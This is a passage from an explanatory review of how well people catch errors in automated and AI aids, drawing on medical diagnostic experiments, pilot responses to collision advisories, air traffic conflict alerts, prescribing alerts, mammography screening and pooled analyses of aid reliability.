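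Specialists working in their own field can be more resistant to advice. Küper and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists classifying skin images. According to a summary by Choudhury and colleagues, the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but relied little on either and mostly kept to their own judgement. This produces a good catch rate but loses much of the benefit when the AI is right. But Choudhury and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which substantial subgroups of radiologists, as well as physicians with less expertise in radiology, repeatedly followed inaccurate advice.

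### Judging before seeing the advice

If people defer to an aid because they see its answer first, one remedy is to make them answer before they see it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) argued that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. The idea also appeals in medicine because it fits how doctors already ask for second opinions.

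Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and could then revise both after seeing the AI's classification.

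The researchers told everyone the AI was 96% accurate. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI classification in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% is a catch rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 66%. In the first block, the AI got one classification in ten wrong, so accuracy can't be split exactly into acceptance and catch rates. The acceptance rate was about 79% if everyone caught that error and about 90% if nobody did.

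The physicians would have done better without the AI in all but the first of the four blocks, and in that block they did worse with the AI than it did alone. We can infer this from the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, whose initial answers did not become measurably less accurate as the AI deteriorated.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't help participants catch errors. In the last block, participants who answered first caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. From the reported averages and spread, we calculate a 95% confidence interval for the effect of answering first of about 27 points worse to 2 points better. This is weak evidence of harm, and any benefit in this task is probably small.

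Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. Ten of these had seen the AI's answer first, and eight had answered first.

Part of the explanation may be that a first answer reveals a disagreement but not who is wrong. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are:

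(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 to 1

A physician who trusts the 96% figure should therefore defer to the AI in most disagreements, however carefully they listened. Deferring becomes a mistake only once the AI has deteriorated, which the physician can know only by tracking how often they disagree with it. They would disagree on about two recordings in ten if the AI were working and about eight in ten if it were always wrong.

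Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were as good as before, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. AI can also affect confidence without changing an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when trainee radiologists changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

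Clinicians' first answers might still be useful to someone else. A hospital that recorded them could count disagreements automatically and would notice within a few dozen cases if the rate jumped from two in ten to eight in ten. The experiment also leaves open whether it would help to give the first answer to a second person, as a control-room crew might do.

The experiment's results also may not apply elsewhere, because participants had only a recording and a few facts about the patient to consult when they and the AI disagreed. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined a useless AI with mismatched sound and pictures, so we can't separate the effects of the two.

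### Experience as a partial protection

The mammogram experiment gives the clearest sign that experience helps. Very experienced radiologists caught at least 45.5% of wrong suggestions, more than twice the share that inexperienced radiologists caught. They accepted right suggestions just as often, so they were better at telling right from wrong, not just more suspicious. They still gave the wrong grade to more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

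The other results mostly agree, but the evidence is weaker. The very experienced readers of the brain scans showed no overall shift towards the AI's false findings, but there were only three of them. Student radiographers lost more accuracy than qualified ones when the AI was wrong, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Experience made no difference with the heart sounds.

In the pathology study, more experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimates. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can also mean underusing good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* shows how that can happen. Five certified cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed severe narrowing in 20.6% of cases. The AI gave a high probability to every severe case, but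 the cardiologists' error rate fell only slightly with its help.

Most of the cardiologists' errors involved patients with a low pressure difference across the valve, which makes a severe narrowing look milder than it is. The AI's correct prompts often failed to change their minds in these cases, where they most needed help. A cardiologist who has learned to rely on the pressure reading has a reason to reject the AI's answer, but in these patients the reading is misleading. Experience protects people against errors they know how to recognise, but it may protect them less when their own habits cause the error.

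### Why the results differ

Catch rates in these experiments range from about 20% to 64%. The table gives the figures for each task, with the best available measure of how people do on the same cases without advice.

| Task and participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Correct without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 30% | 80% | at least 20% | not measured |
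| Mammograms, very experienced | 30% | 82% | at least 46% | not measured |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | about 50% | not reported | about 23% | 63% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | about 50% | not reported | about 63% | 63% |
| Limb X-rays, students | 43% | 57% | 49% | 59% |
| Limb X-rays, qualified | 43% | 65% | 64% | 69% |
| Written cases, mostly nurses | 52% | 84% | 50% | not measured |
| Heart sounds, last block | 100% | none to accept | 58% | above 58% |

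The studies seem to disagree partly because they report different figures. The students looking at X-rays gave the wrong answer after 51% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, but their accuracy fell by only 9.6 points, because they would have got 41% of those cases wrong anyway. The mammogram experiment gives only the first kind of figure, the error rate after wrong advice. The pathologists' 7% is closer to the second kind, the change in accuracy, and has a much larger denominator, so it can't be compared directly with the inexperienced radiologists' 80% failure rate.

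Researchers can report some of these figures only if they record people's first judgements. Giving a first judgement could also help people catch errors, but the heart-sound experiment found no such benefit.

Difficult tasks limit how often people can catch wrong advice, because those who can't find the right answer themselves can reject the advice only by luck or general suspicion. People also have less reason to follow the AI when they are sure of a diagnosis than when they are guessing and have nothing to lose. This may be why the dermatologists relied on it so little. The radiographers' moderate response is surprising, given how close they were to guessing.

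The kind of error also affects how often people catch it. A mammogram grade that is one step too high is hard to refute, and the AI's false findings on the brain scans included widened and divided arteries that a novice could easily mistake for an aneurysm. Experimenters who plant errors can raise or lower the catch rate by choosing how plausible to make them. Studies that use a model's real errors, like the pathology and X-ray studies, avoid that problem, but their results depend on that model's weaknesses.

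How often the advice was wrong doesn't explain the pattern in the table. Wrong advice was least common for the mammograms, where inexperienced radiologists did very badly, but inexperienced readers of the brain scans did about as badly with a much higher share of wrong advice. The experiments differ in so many other ways, though, that these differences could easily hide an effect of the error rate. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give similar clinicians the same cases and vary only how often the AI was wrong.

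That test would be worth running, because no hospital would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong a third or half of the time. As in the flight simulators, people who see errors this often probably catch a larger share of them than they would at work. Clinicians might also accept a good tool's advice more often than these figures suggest, because they would have less reason to make a habit of rejecting it.

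## Records from systems in use

In everyday work, aids make errors at their natural rate and people have real passengers or patients to protect, so records of that work avoid the main weakness of experiments with frequent planted errors. The records usually show the aid's output and what the person did next, but seldom whether the output was correct. For example, prescribing software can log an allergy warning and the doctor's decision to dismiss it, but someone has to read the patient's chart to find out whether the warning was right.

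Records often give an override rate, less often an acceptance rate, and seldom a catch rate, because organisations rarely re-examine output that nobody disputed.

### Pilots and collision-avoidance advisories

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft. When it calculates a risk of collision, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as climb, descend or level off. US crews are supposed to comply with every advisory unless they think doing so would be dangerous, or they can see the other aircraft and are sure they will stay clear of it.

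The aircraft also transmits its advisories to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can compare each advisory with what the aircraft did. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, made this comparison for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, using 12 months of data from the busy airspace over western and central Europe. The data contained 1,256 initial advisories in nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years.

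The analysis covered the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. For 144 of these, the pilots' response couldn't be judged because the transmission didn't include the vertical speed they had to avoid. The rest were assessed by two methods. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed. The lenient method allows the pilot five seconds to react and then a normal rate of acceleration.

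| Response eight seconds after the advisory | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS directs it to level off. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and slows the climb at the expected rate will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds after the advisory. The strict method counts this as flying in the opposite direction, while the lenient method counts it as following the advisory. *What's going on up there?*, a short article about the study by Drozdowski and Michalski, gives the strict figures among its key points, including that pilots flew 58% of advisories in the opposite direction or didn't follow them. Many of those pilots were only slower than the standard requires,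 but readers could easily take the figure as a sign of widespread defiance.

By 12 seconds, the two methods give nearly the same result, 55% and 54%. The sampling error on the strict eight-second figure is about plus or minus three percentage points, so the scoring rule affects that figure far more than chance does. The rule would matter even more if "accepting" an advisory meant any clear movement in the right direction, because that share is about 90% under the lenient method.

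About two thirds of the advisories were to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, 1,000 feet beyond. Most of these aircraft would have levelled off anyway, so radar data can't show whether a pilot obeyed the advisory or carried on as planned. This is the problem of agreement without reliance that Schemmer and colleagues describe.

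Advisories to climb or descend are a better test because they more often require something the pilot hadn't planned. By the lenient method, pilots followed 85 of these 270 advisories (31%) and responded too weakly to another 104. In 72 cases (27%), they didn't respond or went the wrong way. The test is clearest when the aircraft is in level flight, because any climb or descent is then a visible change. Pilots followed the advisory in two of the 38 such cases and showed no response in 24.

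By the strict method, pilots followed only 11 of 68 climb and descend advisories above about 29,000 feet, a smaller share than between 3,000 and 10,000 feet. A common explanation for ignored advisories, that the pilots could see the other aircraft and knew they would miss it, doesn't easily account for this difference, because it is more plausible at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly. Michalski and Drozdowski didn't investigate the reasons, but they cite a 2017 survey in which many pilots admitted that crews often don't follow advisories.

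None of these figures is a true acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many of the advisories were correct. An advisory can meet all of TCAS's criteria even though the aircraft would have passed safely without it. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) notes that some aviation organisations want fewer advisories, especially where people consider them unnecessary. The data also exclude dangerous encounters in which TCAS issued no advisory, because the researchers started from the advisories it did issue.

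Michalski and Drozdowski examined whether following the advisories made flights safer. They compared the vertical gaps in encounters where the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. For climb and descend advisories, the gap averaged about 450 feet when pilots followed the advisory, 310 feet when they responded too weakly or not at all, and 230 feet when they went the wrong way. These averages combine the separate results for climbs and descents, and come from only 5, 23 and 10 cases respectively. They may understate the benefit, because the analysis leaves out encounters in which complying kept the aircraft more than 1,000 feet apart vertically.

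The pattern reversed for advisories to stop climbing. The gap averaged 615 feet when pilots followed the advisory and 872 feet when the strict method scored them as going the opposite way. Michalski and Drozdowski explain that most of those pilots levelled off late, still well clear of the other aircraft. This also suggests that many level-off advisories concerned aircraft that would have stopped at a safe altitude anyway.

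Compliance figures also leave out aircraft whose TCAS was not giving advisories. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 1,715 reported that TCAS was not operating, and another 696 had it in a mode that points out nearby traffic but never recommends a manoeuvre. Michalski and Drozdowski believe crews selected this mode by mistake in most cases, though some aircraft probably had technical faults.

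### Controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have a similar aid on the ground, software that projects the paths of aircraft and issues a conflict alert if two are about to come too close. After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked its researchers to find out what controllers usually do. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched 607 conflict alerts to recordings of controllers' voices. Anything a controller said to address the conflict counted as a response, including warnings and instructions given before the alert.

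| | En-route centres | Facilities near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 231 | 376 |
| No response | 62% | 44% |
| First response before the alert | about 25% | about 37% |
| First response after the alert | about 13% | about 19% |

The last two rows are estimates. Of the aircraft that received a response, 67% received it before the alert, and we applied that share to both kinds of facility. So the alert could have prompted the controller's first response in fewer than one case in five. Even then, controllers typically waited 78 seconds before telling a pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds before giving an instruction. Some may have been acting on what they saw on the radar rather than on the alert.

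Controllers often had good reasons not to respond to alerts, so an override rate of 62% or 44% does not necessarily mean that they neglected them. About half of the aircraft involved in en-route alerts were military flights, training flights or others that may have arranged their paths with controllers in advance. Many alerts were also very brief. In en-route centres, 31% lasted no more than 12 seconds, while Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller needs at least 20 seconds to recognise a conflict, radio the pilot and see the aircraft respond.

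Allendoerfer and colleagues conclude that 81% to 87% of the alerts were nuisances or unnecessary, because the controller either didn't respond or had already acted. But this classification depends partly on what controllers did, so it can't be used to measure how well they judge alerts. If an alert counts as a nuisance whenever a controller ignores it without harm, then ignoring it was correct by definition. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell what a controller knew when the alert sounded.

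The outcomes give some independent evidence that most ignored alerts ended safely, since none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an officially recorded loss of safe separation. But the voice recordings covered only 311 alerts that controllers didn't respond to. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of such cases could still end in a recorded loss, so the rare failure that prompted the research remains possible. An aircraft may also avoid a conflict by luck or because its pilot sees the danger, so a safe outcome doesn't prove that the alert was wrong.

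#### Testing for a cry-wolf effect

Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that so many nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers to real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested this with radar tracks from five facilities. The tracks gave them something close to a ground truth for classifying 497 alerts as true or false and for checking whether and how soon an aircraft changed course, and whether it came too close to the other aircraft.

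Of the alerts, 47% were false. Wickens and colleagues found no more missed or delayed responses to true alerts at facilities with more false ones, and no increase in losses of separation. More missed or delayed responses would have suggested that controllers had learned to ignore alerts. Controllers often acted before the alert, as Allendoerfer and colleagues had also found. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), gives slightly different figures of 495 alerts and 45% false, with the false share ranging from 28% to 58% across facilities.

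The comparison covers only five facilities, which probably differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. If controllers in the busiest centres were also the most experienced, for example, their skill could have hidden a cry-wolf effect. All five also had many false alerts, so the study can't show how controllers would respond to a system that was almost always right.

Still, the result is a useful check on the student-pilot experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, in which pilots complied less with alerts when more of them were false. Those pilots were steering with a joystick and needed the alert to draw their attention to the traffic, whereas watching traffic is a controller's main job. Controllers usually know about a conflict already and can discount the alert, so false alerts may do less harm than they would to someone who depends on the warning.

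The difference between 47% false and more than 80% unnecessary is mostly a matter of definition. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes alarms with no justification from nuisance alarms, which are correct by the system's rules but continue because the software hasn't detected the controller's solution. For example, a controller may already have told a pilot to turn, ten seconds before the alert. The software's projection is then accurate for the data it has, but the alert adds nothing. Whether such an alert counts as correct, and therefore the acceptance rate, depends on whether it is judged against the aircraft's projected path or the controller's need for a warning.

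### Plant alarms and accident reports

Control rooms in power stations and refineries also log their alarms, but the logs are better evidence of workload than of judgement. Operators usually have to press a button to acknowledge an alarm. They may press it because they have understood the problem and plan to act, or only to silence a distracting noise. Counting acknowledgements as acceptance would make operators appear to accept nearly every alarm.

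During a serious plant disturbance, alarms can arrive too fast for operators to check each one. In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Even if we knew which alarms were correct, we could learn little about the operators' judgement, because they had no time to assess each alarm. The relevant failure was in the system that presented so many alarms at once.

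Accident investigations examine single decisions in much more detail. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and by then the reactor core was severely damaged.

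The President's Commission that investigated the accident could establish the actual state of the plant, what evidence the operators had and why they misread it. High temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve pointed to escaping coolant. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings there and discounted them. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made the important ones harder to pick out. No simulator experiment gives such a full account of how an omission error can develop in an experienced crew.

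The Three Mile Island accident is only one missed error, and the errors that crews catch are much less well documented. In 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators recognised the problem after about 20 minutes and stopped the leak. That event became widely known mainly because of the later accident. A collection of accident reports would include nearly all the disastrous misses and very few of the catches, so the catch rate calculated from it would be close to zero however good the operators were.

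Investigators can also be misled about the aid's role. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that when clinical software wrongly gives no warning and a doctor misses the diagnosis, the incident record will show an ordinary oversight by the doctor, because the software did nothing that anyone would think to report. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't count such cases, but the mechanism is plausible. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the misleading light was a visible part of the control panel, and the investigators had every reason to examine it.

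### Prescribing alerts and chart reviews

Hospitals have unusually good data on overrides, because prescribing software logs each warning and often asks the doctor for a reason to dismiss it. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Doctors overrode 52.6% of the alerts. The researchers checked a sample of these overrides against patients' charts and judged an average of 53% to be appropriate.

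The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Doctors overrode allergy warnings and warnings about kidney function almost equally often, at 77% and 78%, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone would not have shown this difference. Given the chart reviews, the allergy warnings look badly designed, while the kidney warnings look like advice that doctors should have taken more often.

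But this review doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody judged whether the alerts that doctors accepted were correct. If the 53% applied to all the overrides, of every 100 alerts doctors would have rightly rejected about 28, wrongly rejected 25 and accepted 47. The catch rate and the rate of accepting correct alerts both depend on how many of those 47 were wrong.

| Wrong alerts among the 47 accepted | Catch rate | Acceptance rate |
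|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65% |
| 10 | 74% | 60% |
| 25 | 53% | 47% |

In the bottom row, doctors reject 53% of wrong alerts and 53% of right ones, so they can't tell them apart. In the top row, they catch every wrong alert. The published figures are compatible with both rows. Doctors have little reason to accept a warning that is clearly irrelevant, so the true figures are probably closer to the top row. But accepting a wrong warning can deprive a patient of a useful drug, and only a review of accepted alerts would show how often that happens.

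Reviewers also have difficulty judging alerts that are correct about a risk but don't justify a change. For example, an alert may warn of an interaction between two drugs that the patient has taken together for years without trouble. If the reviewers call the override appropriate, the calculation above counts the alert as incorrect. It might be fairer to call it correct but unhelpful, like a conflict alert about aircraft that a controller has already told to turn.

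### AI in breast cancer screening

Screening programmes can check more of an aid's output than prescribing systems can, because biopsies and later examinations reveal many of the cancers. The German PRAIM study (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, including 260,739 whose radiologists used an AI system. Two radiologists examined each set of mammograms. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI system rated the images as highly suspicious, it displayed a warning prompting the radiologist to look again.

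The warning appeared for 3,959 women, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them (27%). Radiologists then discussed these cases further and recalled 541 women for more tests, of whom 204 were diagnosed with cancer. At least one radiologist had initially missed each of these cancers, although the second might still have found some of them. About 38% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 18% of all recalls in the AI group.

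Most women with a warning probably didn't have cancer, so the 27% doesn't measure how often radiologists accepted correct warnings. Dismissing a false warning spares a healthy woman the worry of a recall. The number of correct warnings that radiologists dismissed depends on how many of the other 2,882 women had cancer.

| Share of dismissed warnings that were right | Cancers missed | Acceptance rate for correct warnings |
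|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | about 58 | about 78% |
| 5% | about 144 | about 59% |

This calculation assumes that the 204 diagnoses were the only correct warnings radiologists accepted. Some women whose cases were discussed but taken no further may also have had cancer, which would raise the acceptance rate slightly but lower the final benefit. To find the missing number, researchers would have to follow the women with dismissed warnings until their next screening and count the cancers found in the meantime. But a cancer diagnosed two years later might not have been visible on the original images.

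These warnings also appeared only when the AI model and the radiologist disagreed. The figures in the last column therefore estimate what Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance, rather than acceptance over all cases. They would be much higher if they included the many cancers that both the AI model and the radiologist noticed.

PRAIM also produced data that are rare in this field, on people catching an aid's silent errors. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the many examinations that the AI model had labelled normal. The catch rate can't be calculated from this count alone, because it also depends on how many cancers both the AI model and the radiologists missed. The radiologists caught half of the AI model's errors if they missed another 20 of these cancers, but only a tenth if they missed 180.

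An example from Karraz and Shahin shows why finding the denominator takes so much work. They imagine software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. Suppose that 200 people in 10,000 have a nodule and that the software falsely flags 5% of the others. It will mark 190 nodules correctly, miss ten and return "no findings" for 9,320 people. An auditor would have to re-read about 930 of those X-rays to find one missed nodule, and a sample of 200 would usually contain none.

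Karraz and Shahin expect people to check less when such software flags nothing, because they take that as reassurance. They also argue that cognitive forcing can't help in these cases, since there is no recommendation to resist. This is true if the software asks for an independent judgement only after it has flagged something, but not if radiologists record their own reading of every image before the software shows any result. Even then, the catch rate might not improve, since recording a judgement first brought no benefit in the heart-sound experiment.

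### Planted test items at airport checkpoints

Airport security measures misses more directly during daily work, using a method called threat image projection. While officers at X-ray checkpoints check passengers' bags for weapons, the software occasionally adds a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. If the officer flags the item, the software reveals that it was a test and records a hit. If the officer clears the bag, the software records a miss.

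An ordinary X-ray machine displays the bag without marking suspicious objects, so the result is strictly a detection rate. It would be a catch rate if the machine marked such objects and the test included some that it had missed.

The main advantage of using fictional items is the number of tests. Suppose an officer examines 2,000 bags a week and one in 100 contains a fictional item. After 20 weeks, the officer has been tested on 400 items, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about five percentage points. Real bombs are too rare for an officer's record with them to provide a usable figure.

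Managers also need to know how often the officer flags harmless bags. In a hypothetical example, one officer detects 80% of the fictional items and flags 5% of harmless bags, while another detects 90% and flags 25%. The first officer is better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 2.5 compared with 2.0. The second would also send five times as many passengers' bags to a manual search.

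#### What the tests can miss

Fictional items have to look like real ones, which is hard to guarantee. The software adds the picture of a weapon to an existing image, and the result may have odd edges or show an object lying where no real object could fit. Officers who see the same few pictures for months may also learn to recognise them. If an officer instantly spots three items in ten for such reasons and has an overall detection rate of 80%, the rate for the convincing items is only about 71%:

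(0.80 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 = 0.71

Officers also know that the tests exist and receive feedback after each one, which probably makes them more careful. This would be a serious flaw in an experiment on how people behave when nobody is testing them, but it matters less at a checkpoint that runs the tests permanently, because the extra care is part of normal performance there. The detection rate fairly describes that performance as long as the testing continues, but it does not apply to a checkpoint without tests.

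Frequent tests also change how often officers expect to find something. In the invented example, an officer sees 20 fictional threats a week but might never see a real bomb in a whole career. As with the simulator pilots who knew that failures would come, the measured detection rate may be higher than it would be if the fictional threats were as rare as real ones. An airport could test for this by showing fictional threats to many officers at different rates. If officers detected 80% of threats when one bag in 100 contained one but only 65% when one in 1,000 did, the usual figure would be too high.

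Other workplaces would need a safe way to cancel a test. This is easy at a checkpoint, because the fictional gun disappears from the screen and the bag contains nothing dangerous. Nobody could responsibly send a false collision advisory to an aircraft in flight, because the correct response to a real one is to manoeuvre at once. A hospital might plant a wrong AI diagnosis if someone could intercept the decision before it affected treatment. It would be safer to mix archived scans from former patients into a radiologist's daily work, with some wrong AI findings added, provided that nothing in the file showed that these cases were tests.

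## Analyses that pool many studies

Catch rates in the experiments described so far range from near zero to 95%. No single experiment can show whether the people, the tasks or the aids account for these differences, but pooling many experiments might. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several studies into one estimate, while a scoping review mainly tallies what researchers measured and the direction of their results. Most pooled results concern how well people performed overall with an aid, not how often they accepted correct output or caught incorrect output.

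### The 70% threshold

According to a widely cited rule, an automated aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. The rule comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes Wickens and Dixon's method and then redoes the analysis.

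Wickens and Dixon included a study only if it compared people using an imperfect aid with people working without one, and reported how often the aid was right. The aid couldn't use information that its users lacked, and users had to know, from experience or at least from a warning, that it could fail. Each comparison scored +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies that tested several levels of reliability scored +2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), so an aid would stop helping once between 23% and 37% of its outputs were wrong. The one in five from Skitka's data is just below that range.

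Scoring by statistical significance loses a lot of information. Rein and colleagues instead use Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. In their data, a benefit of 0.97 wasn't significant and one of 0.43 was, so the older method would have scored the larger benefit 0 and the smaller one +1.

They also dropped seven of the original 16 studies. Some had no comparable unaided group, including the 1993 experiments on constant and changing reliability. With three additional studies, they had 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and fitted this line:

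d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The fitted line crosses zero, where an aid neither helps nor harms, at 65% reliability. This is close to the original figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. If the true value were 39%, an aid could be wrong about six times in ten and still do no harm. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 34 comparisons as independent when many come from the same experiment. Reliability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

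#### The part played by workload

Rein and colleagues list whether people had other work to do in each comparison, and grouping the results that way gives a striking pattern.

| What people had to do | Comparisons | Reliability of the aids | Worse with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 19 | 67% to 98% | 0 |
| Several tasks, performance measured on the main one | 3 | 67% to 88% | 0 |
| Several tasks, performance measured on a lesser one | 12 | 60% to 80% | 9 |

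In every comparison where an aid did harm, people had several tasks. This fits the 1993 experiments, in which people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. Wickens and Colcombe cite the 2007 analysis for the related point that alarms are most useful to people with several tasks. Whether an aid is good or bad would then matter most to busy people.

But all nine harmful results come from two studies by one research group, using similar flight tasks, and none of the aids in the bottom row was more than 80% reliable. The data can't separate the effect of workload from the effects of that group's simulations or unreliable aids. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies there would be no crossover point to estimate.

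#### Why one threshold can't fit every task

A bad aid may distract people who ignore it, but it can't mislead them. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better without it. The harm depends on how accurate they are unaided. Someone who always followed the aid would break even when its reliability equalled their unaided accuracy. An aid that is right 90% of the time would therefore harm such a person if they were right 95% of the time alone, but even a 65% reliable aid would help if they were right only 55% of the time. The radiographers studied by Rainey and colleagues were close to guessing, and they improved on balance with an AI model that was right on only 57% of examinations, though some of the gain probably came from seeing more images.

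Reliability can also be a misleading measure of a warning system, because it counts the times the system correctly gives no alarm. One aid in the pooled data missed six in ten signals, and six in ten of its alarms were false. It still counts as 95% reliable, because most of the time there was no signal and it gave no alarm.

Rein and colleagues had this problem when they applied their threshold to Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above 72%, the top of their interval, when they counted a large number of cases where it correctly gave no warning about aircraft that stayed apart, and below 39%, the bottom, when they counted none. The software was the same in both calculations, so a buyer who asks only whether a warning system is "more than 70% reliable" will learn very little.

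### False alarms, misses and checking

Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how much an aid helped and either the share of its alarms that were correct or the share of real events it detected. A higher false alarm rate went with worse performance (a correlation of −0.41), but when they removed four extreme comparisons the correlation became +0.42. This pool of studies therefore can't show whether false alarms do more harm than misses.

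Schuler's doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), pooled experiments that recorded whether people looked at other information before acting on an aid's output. The more often an aid's alarms were correct, the more often people followed them without checking, and the same was true of its silences. Checking seemed to fall faster as silences became more reliable than as alarms did, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

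This is directly relevant to both rates. Suppose, for illustration, that people follow some alarms without checking them, dismiss others without checking them, and always judge the rest correctly after checking.

| | 60% of alarms correct | 90% of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|
| Followed without checking | 40% | 70% |
| Checked first | 50% | 25% |
| Dismissed without checking | 10% | 5% |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 95% |
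| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| False alarms followed, per 100 alarms | 16 | 7 |

The catch rate halves with the better aid, but people follow fewer than half as many false alarms because there are far fewer of them. A falling catch rate means that the people supervising a good aid are a weaker defence against the errors that remain, which matters if those errors are the serious ones, though it doesn't by itself mean that supervision has become less safe.

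### Aids that do more of the work

Aids also differ in how much of the job they take over. Simple ones point out relevant information, and more advanced ones interpret it, recommend an action or carry out the action. Eighteen experiments have compared at least two of these levels. Few reported effect sizes, but ranking the conditions within each experiment gives a correlation between −1 and +1, where +1 means performance always improved as the aid did more.

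While the automation worked, the average correlation between the amount of automation and performance on the main task was +0.51, over 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, over nine experiments. More automation thus tends to improve routine performance but leave people less able to cope with a failure.

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared aids that interpret information with aids that choose or take an action, with correlations of +0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both were by the Berlin psychologists who developed the AutoCAMS studies, so the −0.90 is far less reliable than it looks. It is therefore weak support for letting software diagnose while leaving the choice of action to a person.

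Taking over from automation that has stopped is also a different skill from noticing that its advice is wrong. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects knows that it has failed. The pooled analysis grouped omission and commission errors with questionnaires and memory tests as measures of lost "situation awareness", people's grasp of what the system is doing. The average correlation for these measures was weaker, at −0.29 over 11 experiments, four of which found no relationship. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, people followed wrong advice about the same number of times with all three versions of the aid.

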